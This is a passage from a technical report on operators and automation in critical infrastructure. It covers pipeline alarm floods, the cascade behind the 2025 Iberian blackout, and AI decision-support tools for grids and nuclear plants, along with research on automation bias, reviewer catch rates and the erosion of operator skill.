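American pipeline regulators were changing their requirements before the Marshall spill. In 2005, the NTSB studied 13 accidents on oil and other liquid pipelines and found that control room staff were slow to recognise the leak in 10 of them. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) issued a control room rule in 2009, but companies did not have to comply until August 2011, a year after the spill. Companies must now check every month for safety alarms that staff have switched off or that have sounded falsely,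 and verify the alarm limits every year. The rule sets no maximum alarm rate.

Enbridge doubled its emergency simulator sessions to two a year and introduced written records for shift changes. It also banned staff from overriding approved procedures, and told its software analysts to state only whether an alarm was valid. In 2017, PHMSA added a requirement that control room staff train as teams with the colleagues they consult, as the NTSB had recommended.

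In 2022, PHMSA also required companies to equip many new and replaced pipelines with valves that can close within 30 minutes of the company identifying a rupture. Because the 30 minutes begin at identification, the deadline would have made no difference at Marshall, where operators closed the valves a minute after the call.

Good measurements of the results are scarce, because companies can easily count alarms but seldom know how many real failures their operators would have missed. As a baseline, a 2012 study for PHMSA by the engineering firm Kiefner found that control rooms were the first to identify only about 17 percent of pipeline leaks of oil and other hazardous liquids reported between January 2010 and July 2012. Companies therefore can't count on control rooms to find every leak, though the figure is not a failure rate for operators, because some leaks are too small for control room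 instruments to detect.

### Software that groups and ranks alarms

Engineers write suppression rules by hand, which is slow, so researchers have developed software that learns from a plant's alarm records. In 2013, Yue Cheng, Iman Izadi and Tongwen Chen adapted an algorithm that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. Their version measures how similar the order of alarms is in two floods, and gives less weight to the order when alarms sounded almost together. If a new flood resembles an old one with a known cause, the software can group the alarms and display the likely cause above them.

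Researchers often test software that identifies the causes of alarm floods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 20 built-in disturbances. A simulator can produce hundreds of floods with known causes, whereas a real plant may have only a few. But a high score can be misleading if the software was trained on other examples of the same disturbances. A harder test is to leave one disturbance out of the training data and see whether the software reports it as unfamiliar or matches it to the wrong cause.

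Enbridge's records would have been poor training data for a tool like this because they contained very few ruptures and many leak alarms that analysts had attributed to column separation. Software that learned from them might well have given the operators the same wrong diagnosis, expressed as a probability.

Ranking involves a similar risk. Suppose a tool reduces 275 alarms to a list of 20 and includes the most important alarm in 95 of 100 alarm floods (invented figures). Two operators could read the whole list within two minutes, a great improvement on Milford Haven. In the other 5 floods, the alarm they needed would be missing, and operators who had learned to trust the short list would be less likely to search the full one. A plant can limit this risk by preventing the software from ever hiding the few most critical alarms, such as a high level in the flare drum.

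## Grid operators and the 2025 Iberian blackout

Even a clear alarm is of little use if a failure develops faster than a person can respond. Some power grid failures develop over hours and others within seconds, so engineers divide control between machines and people according to how fast the response must be.

| Typical response time | What acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection relays | Disconnect equipment when a reading crosses a set limit |
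| Seconds | Automatic frequency control | Changes power stations' output to match demand |
| Seconds | Automatic load shedding | Cuts off blocks of customers if demand still exceeds supply |
| Minutes | Operators in the control room | Switch lines and other equipment, and instruct power stations |
| Hours to a day | Planners | Decide which power stations must run |

The current in a European grid alternates at 50 cycles a second, and this frequency falls across the whole grid if demand exceeds generation. Within seconds, automatic controls raise the output of some power stations. If the frequency still falls to about 49 cycles a second, relays start to disconnect customers. Operators are on the loop during this automatic response, and afterwards they bring in other power stations to replace the reserves it used.

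The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 took less than 90 seconds and left more than 50 million people without electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. In 2003, Ohio's operators had about an hour between losing their first major line and the wider collapse. The Iberian blackout began with a voltage problem, and Spain's operators controlled voltage largely by hand.

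### Voltage, reactive power and shunt reactors

Voltage is roughly the pressure that drives current through a line. Spain's main lines are built for about 400 kilovolts (kV). Too much voltage can damage equipment, so relays disconnect power stations and customers when it gets too high.

Voltage rises or falls mostly because of reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth many times a second between power stations and the electric and magnetic fields around the equipment, without doing useful work. Engineers measure this reactive power in megavars (Mvar) and ordinary, "active" power in megawatts (MW). The Spanish government's presentation on the blackout, *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*, explains that more reactive power means more voltage, so something has to absorb it to keep the voltage down.

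A high-voltage line produces reactive power when it carries little current and consumes it when it carries a lot, so voltage tends to rise when demand is low. A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power and lowers the voltage nearby. An ordinary one is either on or off. Power stations can also absorb reactive power, and many can adjust the amount continuously and automatically, which engineers call dynamic voltage control.

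Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so a reactor in northern Spain does little to control voltage in the south. Grid companies therefore have to manage voltage region by region, even though frequency is almost the same across the continent.

### A success before the collapse

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Experts from two unaffected grid companies led the panel, although Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's grid, also had a member on it. The panel published its final report on March 20, 2026.

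Late that April morning, Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage across the peninsula rose and fell about every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this oscillation to power electronics in one area of southern Spain. A slower one followed from 12:19 to 12:22, in which distant parts of the European grid swung against each other about every five seconds.

Operators in Spain and France had minutes to act, and they followed a protocol they had agreed in advance. An incident in 2016 had given their companies a reason to prepare one. The operators reduced exports, reconnected lines inside Spain and switched a direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed power level. Both oscillations died down. ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the measures as successful.

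The American research institute EPRI is more critical. Its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) estimates that the late-morning oscillations were still dying away very slowly, and argues that operators countered the oscillations without removing their cause. Iberdrola and Endesa, two electricity companies with a stake in who gets the blame, paid for the review, but its point that the oscillations kept coming back is hard to dispute.

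The measures also raised the voltage. Lower exports reduced the load on lines, and each reconnected line added reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. In one ten-minute period, EPRI counted 17 reactors switched out, 5 lines switched in and 2 changes to the voltage settings of direct-current links, an average of one action every 25 seconds. The software that calculates whether a grid is still secure typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so operators working at this pace can change the grid many times between results.

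By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and voltages were below 420 kV. The grid looked calmer than it had half an hour earlier.

### The cascade

Voltages began to rise again at 12:32:00, as large wind and solar plants reduced their output.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output | About 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
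| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | |

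The three groups of trips removed 2,010 MW in 21 seconds. Smaller wind and solar units had already cut 208 MW in the first minute, and demand from local networks had risen by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off when the voltage got too high. Together, these changes amounted to just over 2,500 MW.

The European grid holds reserves for a sudden loss of about 3,000 MW, so the missing active power doesn't explain the collapse by itself. The lost plants had also been absorbing reactive power. Spanish rules made most renewable plants run at a fixed power factor, which means that the reactive power they absorbed was a fixed fraction of the active power they produced. EPRI gives the most absorbent setting as 0.98, for which the fraction is:

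reactive power absorbed = active power × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.2 × active power

At that setting, the plants that reduced their output by 500 MW would have absorbed 100 Mvar less. The 2,010 MW of trips would have removed about another 400 Mvar of absorption, equivalent to disconnecting three or four large shunt reactors in 21 seconds. The voltage rose, more relays reached their limits, and more plants disconnected.

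Whether such a feedback loop dies out depends on how much each loss causes. Suppose that every 100 MW of trips raises the voltage enough to trip another k × 100 MW. Then:

total loss = first loss × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …)

If k is 0.5, each loss is half the one before, so a first loss of 355 MW leads to a total of 710 MW and the cascade stops. If k is 1 or more, the losses don't shrink, and the cascade continues until nothing is left to trip. In Spain, each group of trips was larger than the one before, as one would expect with k above 1, although other changes were also raising the voltage.

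UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of sync with the rest of the European grid "even with significantly higher inertia values". Some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators.

### The reactors that nobody had time to connect

At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Much of the rest could have absorbed reactive power, but someone had to decide which reactors to use and switch them in.

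Operators had 57 seconds from the start of the voltage rise to the Granada trip and 76 seconds to the trips near Badajoz. EPRI found places where the voltage climbed by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, enough to go from 420 kV, the usual European limit, to 435 kV, Spain's limit.

If an operator had needed 20 seconds to notice the voltage rise, 20 to decide that it was more than another of the morning's fluctuations, and 10 to connect each reactor (invented figures, and probably optimistic), they would have connected one reactor before the trip in Granada and three before the one in Badajoz. After that, they would have had only a second or two to respond.

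Control room operators could see the voltage rising, but pv magazine reports that they had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators were supplying.

Red Eléctrica (2025) replied that its reactors had worked correctly and could not replace dynamic control by power stations. It is right about the equipment's limits, because a reactor absorbs reactive power in one large step, while a generator can adjust within a second and keep adjusting. Once the Badajoz plants had tripped, more reactors would probably not have helped, even with automatic switches.

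But the reply barely covers the minute before that. The panel found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and an automatic switch could have connected reactors within seconds of the voltage starting to rise. How much that would have helped depends on where the idle reactors were.

### What the power stations did

Conventional power stations were supposed to provide the dynamic control that Red Eléctrica was counting on, but several large ones absorbed less reactive power than it required. Red Eléctrica (2026) cites simulations by other panel members in which the blackout did not happen when those stations absorbed more.

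The power stations certainly played a large part in the blackout, but the rules they worked under were loose. A station complied if it met its target in 75 percent of samples taken every five minutes over an hour, so it could miss 3 samples out of 12. The test did not measure how a station behaved during a rise that lasted one minute. The rules also set no financial penalty for missing the target.

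Red Eléctrica's planners assumed that every station would comply fully, and Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots. Both designs depended for their safety on responses that nobody had adequately tested.

Many plants also disconnected too early. The panel found overvoltage relays set below the legal limits, and some that tripped instantly, without a delay to let a brief spike pass. The delay mattered because the spike was short. Voltage in Spain spent only 16 seconds above 110 percent of its nominal value, according to an extract from the panel's report in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The blackout was the first in Europe caused by overvoltage, but it was not classified as a voltage violation in Spain because the European method for classifying grid incidents excludes anything shorter than 30 seconds.

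At Granada, even correct settings might not have been enough. EPRI thinks the voltage on the 400 kV side of the transformer was still within limits but had risen too fast for the automatic tap changer that regulates the 220 kV side. A tap changer typically waits 10 to 60 seconds before it first moves.

Spain also left very little margin between the highest voltage it allowed and the voltage at which power stations could disconnect. Most of Europe limits the voltage on such lines to 420 kV, while Spain allowed 435 kV. Power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. CGCOII, which represents Spain's industrial engineers, puts the usual European margin at 20 kV and Spain's at 5 kV, about the size of a measurement error (CGCOII, 2025). Operators could therefore keep the voltage within the rules and still be a few seconds away from losing generators.

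### The hours when people could have acted

Nobody could reasonably expect an operator to stop the cascade after 12:32:57. The better question is what people did with the hours before it.

Red Eléctrica's planners had scheduled two power stations to control voltage in the south-west. One declared itself unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. According to EPRI, the grid then ran with fewer large stations controlling voltage than on any other day that year.

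The problem was also visible on the day of the blackout. Around 10:30 the voltage began to fluctuate widely, and at one point changed by about 45 kV in five minutes, which caused some large customers to disconnect. EPRI listened to recordings of calls between Red Eléctrica and a local network company, in which the operators discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling stations in the south. They said the market's dispatch order, which calls on the cheapest stations first, was an obstacle to getting more. The recordings don't show whether they thought they had the authority to override it.

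EPRI asks why nobody started more hydroelectric stations, which can start within minutes and help control both voltage and oscillations. Gas-fired stations would have taken longer to start. The question is fair, but the public evidence doesn't show whether enough hydroelectric capacity was available in the right places.

In its statement on the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) rejects the criticism, pointing out that the panel did not list the company's scheduling among the causes and that the company's security analyses had met every criterion. The large utilities' association still blames the company for running too few conventional power stations, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). The Spanish government had already blamed both the company and the utilities in June 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details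 of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025).

Spain's rules limited how high the voltage could go but not how quickly it could change, so an analysis could meet every criterion and still miss the danger of a rapid change.

After the collapse, events moved slowly enough again for people to direct the work. Operators rebuilt the grid in sections, some by starting power stations that need no outside supply and others by drawing power from France and Morocco. Several local restarts failed, and operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring ones. Portugal's grid was back shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 a.m. In October 2026 Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, reprimanded Red Eléctrica over how it coordinated this work and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process, according to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica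 for coordination failures*.

### What the panel recommended and what Spain has changed

The panel recommends that grid companies switch shunt reactors automatically, which is established technology. France's grid company has automated about half of its reactors and similar equipment. EPRI describes a 2022 fault in Sweden during which 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the grid did not collapse.

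The panel also wants renewable plants to respond to voltage, Spain to adopt the 420 kV limit, and grid companies to check power stations' relay settings. Its recommendations are voluntary. CNMC (2026) also proposed improvements but maintained that the grid already had the rules and tools to guarantee supply, whereas the panel called for regulation to adapt.

Spain has moved fastest on renewable plants. The CNMC approved new voltage rules in June 2025, and since March 17, 2026, participating plants have adjusted their reactive power in response to Red Eléctrica's signals, according to SMM's *'Red Eléctrica' Launches Real-Time Voltage Control for Renewables in Spain* (2026). Plants with a combined capacity of 15,000 MW had qualified by the end of October, 5,000 MW of it in three months, Acosta (2026) reported in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*. That is less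 than half of the 32,500 MW that could take part.

New equipment will take longer. A plan from the energy ministry, MITECO, includes 20 more shunt reactors, 8 magnetically controlled reactors, which regulate voltage more precisely, and 4 e-STATCOMs, electronic devices that can absorb or supply reactive power almost instantly. Until enough of this equipment is in place, Red Eléctrica is keeping more gas-fired stations running, a policy it calls "reinforced operation". Economía Digital's *El mecanismo antiapagón de Red Eléctrica le cuesta 120 millones* (2026) puts the cost to renewable producers at €120 million.

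Reinforced operation is a good use of human judgement, because planners decide hours ahead which stations will run and those stations then respond to voltage by themselves. Endesa is also installing sensors that record the state of the grid every 20 milliseconds, according to El Periódico de la Energía's *Endesa incorpora una nueva generación de sensores para monitorizar la red eléctrica* (2026). Such data can help engineers find a badly behaved plant afterwards, but no operator can react to a reading that changes 50 times a second. (The next section covers software that advises operators.)

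### Automatic controls can fail too

The obvious lesson is to automate controls that must act faster than a person can. If voltage can rise dangerously within 30 seconds and an operator needs a minute to connect the shunt reactors, the connection should be automatic.

Most of the equipment that brought the grid down was automatic. Relays disconnected plants that should have stayed on, and fixed power factors made the voltage swings worse. The load shedding worked as intended, but its designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers helps when frequency is falling, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. EPRI thinks the load shedding may have made the overvoltage worse.

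Automatic reactors could also make the voltage swing if they all switch at the same time. Suppose ten reactors in one region each lower the voltage by 3 kV, and all are set to connect above 425 kV and disconnect below 405 kV (invented figures). If the voltage reaches 426 kV, all ten connect at once and it falls to 396 kV. All ten then disconnect, and it returns to 426 kV. Engineers can prevent this by giving each reactor a different delay, so that the first one lowers the voltage to 423 kV and the others stay off.

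Operators can't supervise a relay while it acts, so people have to choose and test those delays beforehand, and check them again when the grid changes. The panel therefore wants grid companies to investigate every unexpected trip during normal operation, when a wrong setting disconnects one power station instead of shutting down a whole grid.

On the evening of April 22, six days before the blackout, the voltage in south-western Spain rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes, passed 440 kV in places and caused relays to disconnect some grid users. When EPRI wrote its review, nobody had published a full report on that event.

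## Operators who approve an AI system's advice

Before the Iberian cascade began, operators spent the morning choosing which lines to reconnect and which shunt reactors to switch out. Software can help with decisions like these, although operators had no time to take advice during the cascade itself. Grid companies and nuclear plants are now adding AI systems that propose an action or point out a problem, and a person decides what to do.

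### Three forms of approval

A company can arrange a person's approval in three ways, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Form of approval | If the person does nothing | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Approve before action | The action does not happen | In the loop |
| Veto within a set time | The action goes ahead when the time runs out | On the loop |
| Review afterwards | The action has already happened | Can only undo it or prevent a repeat |

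Suppose an AI system proposes disconnecting a line while the operator is on the phone about another problem. If the operator has to approve the action, the line stays connected until the call ends, even if it is overheating. If the operator instead has 60 seconds to veto the action, the system disconnects the line without anyone checking the proposal. A veto therefore makes sense only when waiting is usually more dangerous than acting wrongly. Reviewing actions afterwards is reasonable when they are easy to reverse, but not when they could damage a transformer.

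The tools described below that have reached working plants and control rooms all leave the action to a person. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls this "AI-assisted full human control". It says a tool should prove reliable under this arrangement before a company lets it share decisions with the operator or act by itself.

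### Advice on the power grid

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions to deal with congestion, when lines are likely to carry more current than is safe. Operators can often redirect the power at little cost by changing how lines connect inside substations, but there are far too many combinations for a person to try them all.

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how the software searches possible grid configurations. It takes the grid model and the next day's forecasts, and simulates different configurations of nine substations, both with everything working and with any one component out of service. It then looks for the sequence of configurations for the day with the lowest total penalty. Each hour in a configuration adds a penalty that depends on how heavily the lines are loaded, and each change of configuration adds a penalty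 for the switching. Repeating the search with different weights on these penalties produces plans with different trade-offs.

The evening before, the operator sees a table of plans that shows the highest line loading for each hour and the number of substations to change. Yellow and red mark the hours when loading passes a warning threshold. The operator can open the results for individual lines and a drawing of each switch, and then chooses one plan or none. The plans often reduce the loading on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

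The software can produce 20 to 30 plans for each day, but the full search is slow, and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, which its engineers could update about once a month after reviewing new plans with the operators. The shortlist probably omits the best plan on some days, but operators can check familiar plans much more easily.

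*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight senior operators who used the tool. They averaged 90 out of 100 for completing 11 tasks. Their trust in AI tools was more moderate, at 69. But the tool never proposed a poor plan during the test, so the results don't show whether operators would have noticed one.

Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators grid configurations proposed by software and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. They then turned the answers into rules for the software. This is a good use of operators' objections, since the software can then stop making the same unsuitable proposals.

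Other tools work much closer to real time. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) demonstrates an assistant that monitors the grid and suggests switching actions in under three seconds. The operator evaluates the suggestions and confirms one, then the system carries it out and displays the new state of the grid. The three seconds don't include the operator's evaluation, which is likely to take much longer.

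Britain's grid operator, NESO, found switching tools partly developed and operational at 13 grid companies in Europe, Asia and the United States, but considers the technology immature. It is designing software with Alphabet's Tapestry project to improve the instructions it sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists a system design and a mock-up of the operator's screen among the next steps.

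### Reviewing outages in California

The California grid operator, CAISO, has to review requests to take power stations and lines out of service, usually for maintenance. Its staff used to do most of this by hand. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, CAISO began testing Genie, a set of AI agents from the software company OATI, in 2025. It chose to test the agents one at a time because language models can invent information.

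Genie was in daily use by 2026. Khuhro, an OATI executive with a commercial interest in the product, describes it in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Every night, Genie's agents read more than 500 requests for the next day, including free-text notes, compare them with past outages, and produce a report that flags anomalies and gives the evidence for each. Another agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. Human reviewers keep final authority over each request.

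The nightly analysis takes less than eight minutes, or about a second per request. CAISO's staff spend around 40 hours in total reviewing a day's outages, or about three and a half minutes for each of the roughly 700 new requests received daily. Genie could save much of that time, or staff could use it for the hardest cases.

An industry panel that Khuhro describes was asked how companies test for critical events that a model misses. The panel suggested comparing the model with older methods, and argued that people in the loop provide a second line of defence. A reviewer who reads every request does provide one, but a reviewer who reads only the requests that Genie flags will never see a problem that Genie missed. A risk calculation should therefore assume that the second reviewer catches none of the missed events.

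### Nuclear plants and railways

The AI tools that have spread fastest in nuclear plants mainly search documents. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which helps staff find and use information in huge collections of records, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that plants had tested it for six months. Companies have offered AI tools to nearly all of the 94 American reactors this year, and most have accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

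A planned troubleshooting module would go further by taking plant staff through a technical problem step by step and suggesting which equipment might have failed. Nuclear Engineering International reports that each suggestion would cite a source, so that engineers could check the original records before touching anything. This would help them catch invented facts, but it would help less if the software cited a real record and overlooked a more likely fault.

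In PRO-AID, Argonne National Laboratory's diagnostic tool, physics-based models identify the fault from plant data, and a language model only explains the result to the operator. Separate software restricts what the explanation can contain, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. If the models misdiagnose the fault, the operator can still receive a clear but incorrect explanation.

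Rail dispatchers make similar decisions when a train runs late. The Swiss railway's control system offers them alternative routes, and researchers are trying to find better ones with machine learning (Leyli-abadi et al.). The EU project AI4REALNET has demonstrated AI recommendations for railways, air traffic and power grids, according to CORDIS. The project planned to bring its components together on a machine at France's grid company, RTE, in April (AI4REALNET, 2026).

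### Two errors of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by choosing a switching plan that overloads a line. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Requiring approval gives people a chance to prevent the first kind, but it doesn't help with the second, because the system has proposed nothing to approve.

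In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how an automated aid affected students' responses in a simple flight simulation. All 80 students had gauges that were always right, and half also had an aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

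Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had earlier found the same errors among professionals. They put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and introduced several automation failures that the pilots could have spotted on their displays. The pilots missed about 55 percent of these failures. The simulator also gave a false warning of an engine fire, without the other signs that a real fire would produce. Every pilot who received it shut down the engine, although pilots had said beforehand that such a warning alone wouldn't be enough. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

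Of these experiments, the one most like a plant control room used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 engineering students to manage its faults with an aid that diagnosed them, and recorded which readings each student checked before accepting a diagnosis. None of the students checked everything they needed to, but those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. This suggests that operators should practise with wrong advice as well as right advice.

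These studies are small, and most predate modern AI. People may be more suspicious of a language model than of a cockpit warning, or they may find its fluent explanations more convincing. But the results fit those of a 2014 analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. This harm was most likely once the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, the step control rooms take when they add an AI adviser.

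### Explanations and confidence scores

A confidence score can help if it changes with the situation. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 pilots, who flew a simulator in icing conditions with an aid that advised them how to respond. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence rise and fall during the flight. The pilots who saw the changing score stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

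The confidence score has to be accurate, though. If a system reports 95 percent confidence in each of 100 proposals and 20 of them are wrong, the score encourages operators to skip the checks they most need to make. A model's confidence is also hardest to validate in unfamiliar situations.

Explaining an AI system's advice does not always help people judge it. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging product reviews, and found that explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The participants weren't control room operators, but the risk seems to apply to operators too, since one with little time may accept a plausible explanation instead of checking the advice.

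GridOptions shows the advantages and disadvantages of several plans, so the operator has to compare them rather than simply accept or reject one. Its designers expect this to reduce both excessive trust and excessive suspicion. That is plausible, but they still need to test it with bad plans among the options.

### What a reviewer adds, in numbers

In a hypothetical example, an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of which are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 3 percent of the good ones.

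wrong proposals that get through = 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4

good proposals blocked = 990 × 0.03 ≈ 30

The reviewer prevents 6 mistakes and blocks about 30 good actions. Ignoring the reviewer's time, this is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than five times as much harm as blocking a good one. On a grid, a wrong switching action might cause a blackout, while rejecting a good one might only mean paying a power station to change its output. But in an emergency, blocking the right action can be as dangerous as approving the wrong one.

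A reviewer who misses 40 percent of errors is also a much weaker protection layer than the operator in a typical plant calculation, who is assumed to fail 10 percent of the time.

More wrong proposals get through if each one goes ahead unless the reviewer vetoes it within a limited time. Suppose the same reviewer is too busy to check a fifth of the proposals. Two of the 10 wrong proposals then go ahead unchecked, and the reviewer misses 3.2 of the other 8, so about 5 get through instead of 4. During a major disturbance, the reviewer might be too busy to check most proposals, and the veto would then offer little protection.

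### Why people may miss rarer errors more often

If the developers improve the system until only 1 proposal in 1,000 is wrong, and the reviewer still rejects 3 percent of good proposals, about 50 of every 51 rejections will be mistakes. Reviewers who are nearly always wrong when they object will probably start to object less, and so catch a smaller share of the system's errors.

Visual search experiments show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues later found a similar effect in newly trained airport security screeners. Viewers of road scenes also missed more hazards when hazards were rare, as described in the section on driver attention.

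Checking a switching plan differs from looking for a tool in a picture, so the size of the effect in a control room is unknown. Reviewers can also be expected to miss errors because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first, which leaves the subtle ones.

A better AI system can improve overall safety even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. If the catch rate fell from 60 to 30 percent, 0.7 wrong proposals per 1,000 would get past the reviewer with the improved system, compared with 4 before. An analyst who still assumed a 60 percent catch rate would predict 0.4, underestimating the remaining risk by almost half.

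Companies can measure the catch rate by mixing wrong proposals in with the real ones, as airports do when they add fictitious weapons to X-ray images. If reviewers caught 60 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate would probably be between 50 and 70 percent. Planting errors should also keep reviewers more alert, because they would see errors more often. The system would have to prevent anyone from carrying out a planted proposal, and the planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones.

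### What agencies ask of the human

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, written with agencies from five other countries, says that people are ultimately responsible for safety. It warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss critical information that the AI misses, an error of omission. It asks companies to find out how often a system's warnings are false and compare that with the number of real problems. It also asks them to write procedures for intervening and to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant returns to conventional control.

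The guidance, which is voluntary, says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems. If operators approve nearly all of a model's proposals without checking them, the model is making the decisions in practice, even though the arrangement seems to follow the guidance because a person formally decides. The guidance also encourages operators to ask for explanations, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial use.

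A white paper from NERC, the grid reliability body, addresses AI in real-time operations, and the American Public Power Association has summarised it. The paper isn't binding, but NERC's standards already require certified operators in real-time control positions, even when software advises them.

Nuclear regulators have also stopped short of new rules. The Canadian, British and American regulators describe their joint paper as neither a requirement nor guidance (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). In it they call for "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI, NucNet reports. That goal is sensible, but it is hard for an inspector to check whether it has been met.

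The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes an exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Participants wanted plants to verify the data independently and to prevent an AI tool from working outside the conditions it was trained on. They also worried that staff would lose skills (the subject of the next section). They insisted on several different backup barriers for any AI used to justify running a plant closer to its safety limits, so that safety would not depend on one person noticing a bad recommendation.

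## Loss of skill and understanding under automation

People who oversee a machine need to know the job well enough to disagree with its advice, or to do the job themselves if they have to take over. They gain both abilities through practice, and automation removes most of the work that gave them that practice. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, when the typical automated system was a chemical plant, and researchers have been testing the argument since.

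### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers automate the tasks they can specify completely, which tend to be the routine ones. The operator keeps the tasks that engineers could not work out how to automate, and has to take over when something goes wrong. The process is then behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Automation tends to reduce operators' skill. Experienced operators can raise a process to a new level by hand with a few adjustments, and it settles smoothly, while beginners overshoot and then overcorrect. Bainbridge argues that experienced operators who spend a long time only watching a machine come to perform like beginners. Operators who are out of practice also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

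Operators' knowledge of the process also fades without use. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have those skills.

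Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A person who has to take over from a machine in a hurry doesn't have time to do this.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may require the most spending on training. Operators at one plant Bainbridge knew of seem to have reached a similar view, because managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching the process to manual.

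The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. Skill fades over months or years, but a person can lose track of a process within minutes, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon can test only whether people lose track.

### Losing track of the process

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris asked people to make navigation decisions for a car with help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices. They compared five levels of control, from no help to full automation, and then made the expert system fail. People who had a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. Those working with automation noticed the basic information about as well as those working by hand, but understood less of what it meant for the task.

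Endsley and David Kaber followed this up with 30 people and a wider range of automation levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). In normal conditions, people did best when the computer carried out the actions, but this made it harder for them to recover when the computer failed.

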